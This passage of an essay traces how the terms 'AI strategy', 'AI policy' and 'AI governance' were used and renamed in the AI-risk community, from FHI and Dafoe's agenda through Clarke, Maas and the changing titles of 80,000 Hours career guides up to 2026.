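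Governance includes firms and social norms as well as states. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, wrote that it "consists of much more than acts of governments". The point already mattered to the group in 2018, when Leung argued that any plan had to include private firms because they were the only prominent actors with a stated ambition to build artificial general intelligence. People with this view had good reason to avoid "policy" in its everyday sense. The Future of Life Institute changed the title of Creighton's article to make clear that it was not about regulating AI. However, this does not explain why anyone gave up "strategy", which had never meant only what governments do. Brundage had also shown that people could keep "policy" by broadening it to cover all "societal" decisions.

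Dafoe also states in the agenda that people often paired AI governance with AI safety. He writes that safety covers the technical questions of how to build AI, and governance covers the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. But "strategy" had served just as well as a counterpart to "safety". Dafoe had paired the two in Boston, and FHI had listed them side by side. The wish for such a counterpart is therefore unlikely to have been the deciding reason that "governance" replaced "strategy".

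Dafoe's later accounts of the word suggest a more interesting reason. In January 2019 he distinguished governance in the descriptive sense, the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws, from governance in the normative sense, a good set of such processes, usually meaning effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. At an Oxford seminar a year later, *AI Governance and Ethics* (Dafoe and Prunkl, 2020) began with the question of what the term means. Dafoe's example of a theory of governance was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark is a theory about who will make the decisions, and people's fear of that outcome is one reason to want governance in the normative sense as well.

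The two senses would explain how one word could cover both the study of political conflict over AI and the design of better institutions, but Dafoe set them out about a year after the programme had its name, so he may have worked out the justification afterwards. He also kept using the older formula. He told the *Journal of International Affairs* that the "emerging field" explores how humanity can best navigate the transition, as he had said in the agenda. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020), an essay on the field's priorities, restored the words "a world with" from Flynn's version. In the 2022 chapter he put the old formula directly after the two senses.

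Familiarity to outsiders probably mattered more. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe advised students to frame their work on AI so that it "fits within an existing scholarly vocabulary", because professors would then be willing to supervise it. He suggested the governance of emerging technologies as one such frame. His advice was about thesis topics, but he probably also followed it when he named a programme at Oxford. In his 2020 essay, he wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, and warned against an isolated "Island".

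Some funders were also using the word "governance". Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund on 10 January 2017. The Knight Foundation (2022) later put the initiative's awards at about $23 million, to 39 grantees. The word was therefore respectable among donors when Bostrom and Dafoe adopted it, but this does not show that they chose it to please donors. The fund's founders were mostly concerned with the algorithms behind news, loans and jobs, and there is no sign that FHI was thinking of their money. Familiarity also does not explain why "governance" was chosen over "politics", which political scientists knew at least as well and which Dafoe had already used in the name of his research group.

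The last possible reason is that "AI strategy" had acquired a second meaning. According to a chapter in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, national governments, international organisations and consultancies had been launching AI strategies since 2016. Creighton's article uses the word in both senses, describing the Governance of AI Program as "focused on strategy" and then listing China's AI strategy among the things the programme studied. This reason fits the timing better than the others, but it explains only why people would drop "strategy", not why they would replace it with "governance". The ambiguity also can't have troubled Dafoe much, since he put "AI Strategy" first in the title of his talk in January 2019.

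The order of events suggests a simpler reason for the agenda's change of name. FHI was calling it an AI strategy agenda in the autumn of 2017, before the Governance of AI Program got its name. By the time Dafoe published the agenda, he was director of that programme, and any other title would have looked odd. This would explain the signs in the text that one term had been substituted for another. It doesn't explain why he and Bostrom chose that name for the programme. The most likely reason is that academics already understood "governance", while "strategy" increasingly made them think of national plans.

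## How "strategy" and "policy" have been used since 2019

After "governance" became the name of the whole field, people often reused the old words for its parts. They usually called the early work "strategy" and the work towards the end "policy", much as Flynn had done in 2017.

### Strategy and policy as stages of governance

Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, arranged the field on a spectrum from foundational to applied work. Longtermists give great weight to effects on the very distant future, and Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance for that reason. The spectrum runs through five kinds of work:

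- strategy research, which identifies high-level goals
- tactics research, which looks for plans to reach those goals
- policy development, which turns a plan into a precise request to a government or company
- advocacy for the policy
- implementation by civil servants or companies

Clarke lists the "windfall clause", a proposal for sharing AI companies' profits, as an example of tactics. It is meant to serve the high-level goals of weakening the incentive to race and reducing economic inequality. Dafoe had presented the same proposal under policy in 2019, so people still categorized the work differently.

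Clarke counted even fairly narrow questions as strategy research if the answers affect the choice of goals, whereas Brundage had reserved the word "strategy" for "big-picture" questions. One such narrow question is how much computing power the human brain uses. The answer may help to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it will arrive soon, there is less point in slowly training a large number of experts.

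Clarke's order resembles Flynn's but includes the research on policy mechanisms that Leung had found missing from Flynn's scheme. Clarke thought policy work should not wait for strategy research, because talking to officials can show researchers that a plan is politically hopeless and because people who start learning to make policy only when advanced AI is imminent will be too late. Clarke mostly favoured general measures, such as helping governments monitor AI development, and warned against policies that would restrict later choices.

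Matthijs Maas, a researcher with a background in international law, used "strategic" for the disagreements within the field. Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, listed fifteen "strategic perspectives", including a placeholder for any he had missed. Each combines assumptions about the problem with a view of what to do. People with the "partisan" perspective would help one developer reach transformative AI first, while those with the "coalitional" perspective would set up a joint project to avoid a race. The "exploratory" view is that everyone is still too uncertain to act safely, so research must come first. The "network-building" view is that people should gain influence now and advise the decision-makers later. Flynn's 2017 advice, which roughly combined these last two views, was one option among many by 2022.

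One reader objected that it made little sense to adopt one perspective, because the community should do more or less everything on the list. Maas agreed that his framing might suggest an exclusive choice and said he leaned towards a mixture himself. He added that some approaches conflict. For example, some people want to discuss human-level AI openly with policymakers, and others would rather avoid the subject.

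Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of the field's terms, repeats the older definitions. It lists Flynn's formula about navigating the transition under "AI strategy research" and Dafoe's almost identical one under "AI governance". It also includes Brundage's definition of strategy as the study of big-picture policy questions, but not his definition of policy as all societal decision-making about AI. Instead, it lists a definition that treats AI policy as a means of governing AI, covering "concrete soft or hard governance measures" such as codes of conduct, standards and laws, as well as the research behind them.

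Maas separated terms for the tools of intervention from terms for the field. "Strategy" and "policy" have headings only among the tools, while "governance" has one there and also names the field. Dafoe had tried to remove this double use in 2018. The new vocabulary was still not completely settled. Maas recorded identical definitions for "transformative AI governance" and "long-term AI governance", and one definition of "longtermist AI governance" joins "governance", "strategy" and "policy" with slashes. His own proposal was "the study and shaping" of the systems that affect AI, which puts research and practice under one name. He thought the community might eventually have to commit to some terms more deliberately.

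### The titles of one careers guide, 2017 to 2026

80,000 Hours has changed the title of its main guide several times. It now warns readers that Brundage's 2017 guide is probably out of date. The next title was "Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation", which Todd posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 November 2021. The title combines Brundage's long-term policy with Flynn's strategy research and policy implementation. It is unclear whether "policy strategy" means policy and strategy or a strategy for policy. The review's web address still contained "AI policy and strategy", which suggests the first meaning, but Todd also wrote about experts in "AI policy strategy".

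80,000 Hours put "governance" in the title of its career review in 2023, more than five years after FHI had adopted the word for its programme. The 80,000 Hours archive dates the new review to June of that year, and in August *What recent events mean for AI governance career paths* (2023) called it a "brand new career review of AI governance and coordination". 80,000 Hours now defined governance as the processes, structures and systems through which organisations and societies make high-level decisions. It divided the work into six categories: government work, industry work, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing, international coordination, and "Research on AI policy and strategy". The last of these had been the subject of the whole 2017 guide.

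The review opens with the surge of interest in governing AI after the release of ChatGPT. It does not explain the change of title, but the range of jobs may explain it. Todd's review had described a field with only a handful of researchers working on strategic issues or long-term policy. By 2023 a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities before their release. "Strategy" would be an odd name for that work, and "policy" in the everyday sense doesn't fit very well either, because the companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily.

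"Coordination" soon disappeared from the title. Fenwick (2024) narrated the review as *AI governance and policy* on 28 March 2024. 80,000 Hours updated it that August and still listed it in its menu in June 2026. By then the organisation was also dividing the subject into smaller reviews. Its *Earning to give* mentioned separate ones on AI policy in the US government, technical governance and AI security. The following month, 80,000 Hours also had a review called *AI policy and strategy research*, nearly the same title as Brundage's guide.

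| Date | Title at 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Guide to working in AI policy and strategy |
| November 2021 | Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation |
| June 2023 | AI governance and coordination |
| By March 2024 | AI governance and policy |
| By June 2026 | AI policy in the US government (separate review) |
| By July 2026 | AI policy and strategy research (separate review) |

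"Strategy" and "policy" have been paired again, with a different meaning. 80,000 Hours now distinguishes "policy development", working out which policies would reduce the largest risks, from "strategy and feasibility", working out which policies are achievable, who would have to support them and how officials would enforce them. Strategy in this sense begins after somebody has a policy in mind, whereas for Flynn it came before policy.

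The advice about timing has changed as well. 80,000 Hours now advises people to start on concrete policies even before they know what the risks will be. Its main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that began studying export controls and other AI questions in 2019, when few policymakers were interested. When the government later needed expertise, CSET's researchers were ready to testify to Congress. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* adds that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, whereas Flynn had thought in 2017 that good ideas were the bigger bottleneck.

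CSET's record is good evidence that people can gain influence by starting early, as the commenter from Washington had told Flynn. It is weaker evidence against Flynn's worry about harmful policies that are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours concedes that it can be difficult to tell, even afterwards, whether a policy did good and whether a particular piece of research influenced it.

### Older words in new names

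Some organisations and career paths now have the older words in their names. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy uses both. 80,000 Hours describes the institute's subject as AI policy where it meets national security, "compute governance" (control over the computing power that AI needs) and international strategy. It lists the institute alongside the Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor of Dafoe's programme at FHI. A newcomer could not tell from the two names how the organisations differ. Not all new courses have returned to the older words. The one that 80,000 Hours recommends, by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, is called "Frontier AI Governance".

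The return of "macrostrategy", a word closely associated with FHI, is more surprising. 80,000 Hours' *Narrations* lists a reading of a career review called "Macrostrategy research" under 20 April 2026. In the review, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes macrostrategy as work on very large open questions, such as what the biggest threats to humanity are and what it would mean for the future to go well. She is especially keen on research about the future of AI. FHI defined macrostrategy and AI strategy separately in 2017, but Qureshi's version includes some of both. 80,000 Hours lists it as a separate path from governance and policy, so the question of what humanity should aim for, which Dafoe had included in AI governance as "ideal governance", now also falls under macrostrategy.

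Qureshi calls the path very neglected, and according to the description of the narration, advanced AI makes the work more urgent. These reasons for doing the research don't explain the choice of the word, though anyone who had followed FHI would have recognised it.

People also kept using "AI strategy" informally. Two forum posts from early 2023 that link to Maas's series use the phrase in their titles. One of the people behind the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was pleased that readers might use it as a second-level introduction to "AI strategy". The survey was about which goals people in the field should pursue, so this use of the term fits Clarke's definition of strategy research.

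### Business meanings and the charge of vagueness

A reader who looks up these terms in 2026 may find quite different meanings. In business, "AI governance" often means a company's internal controls over who may approve an AI system, how staff check it for bias, and what records they keep. IAPP's *Key terms for AI governance* (2023) is a glossary from a professional body for people who work on privacy. Its 99 terms include "accountability", "AI audit" and "AI assurance", alongside technical vocabulary such as "classification model". A company's "AI strategy" is usually its plan for adopting AI, such as which tasks to automate first.

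The business meaning of "governance" overlaps with the older community's meaning. Maas recorded a definition of "governance practices" as the internal policies, processes and structures that AI laboratories use to try to reduce risk. A bank that checks its lending software and a laboratory that decides whether a new model is safe to release are both doing AI governance in the business sense, but only the laboratory's decision would have interested most readers of Dafoe's agenda. The two meanings of "AI strategy" overlap much less, because a company can have a good plan for using AI without any view about what advanced AI will do to humanity.

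National AI strategies often outline how a country intends to govern AI, as the legal scholar Gasser notes in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*. This makes governance a part of strategy, whereas Clarke placed strategy research under governance. Gasser cites a comparison of 22 countries' strategies that sorts them by how strongly the state intervenes and by whether it mainly stimulates AI or controls it.

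Gasser also calls governance "a highly amorphous concept" whose meaning varies between cultures and contexts, a complaint similar to one Calo made in 2017. Gasser nevertheless avoids a sharp definition. He includes everything from ethical principles to binding law, at every level from the city to the world, and counts professional associations as well as legislatures among those who govern. His reason is that authority over AI is scattered among many bodies, some of which a narrower term would leave out. He borrows the political economist Elinor Ostrom's term "polycentric" for this arrangement, in which the bodies make overlapping decisions and none has the last word.

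Dafoe gave a different defence of breadth, in a passage that Maas quotes. He wanted the field to welcome people with different motives, because the knowledge missing from a problem may be spread across many disciplines. He also favoured work on present problems that would also help with extreme ones later. This is a practical argument for a word that lawyers, engineers and longtermists can all accept, even if they mean somewhat different things by it.

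These replies are fairly convincing when "governance" is the name of a field, but they do less to answer Calo's worry about authority passing from the state to industry. Gasser mentions both the growing role of governments as regulators and the heavy lobbying by large technology companies, and a term that covers every kind of rule-making does not settle whether governments or companies should prevail. He accepts that vagueness is dangerous in legislation, where the meaning of a term has real consequences. Anyone drafting a law therefore has to specify which body must do what, whatever the field is called.
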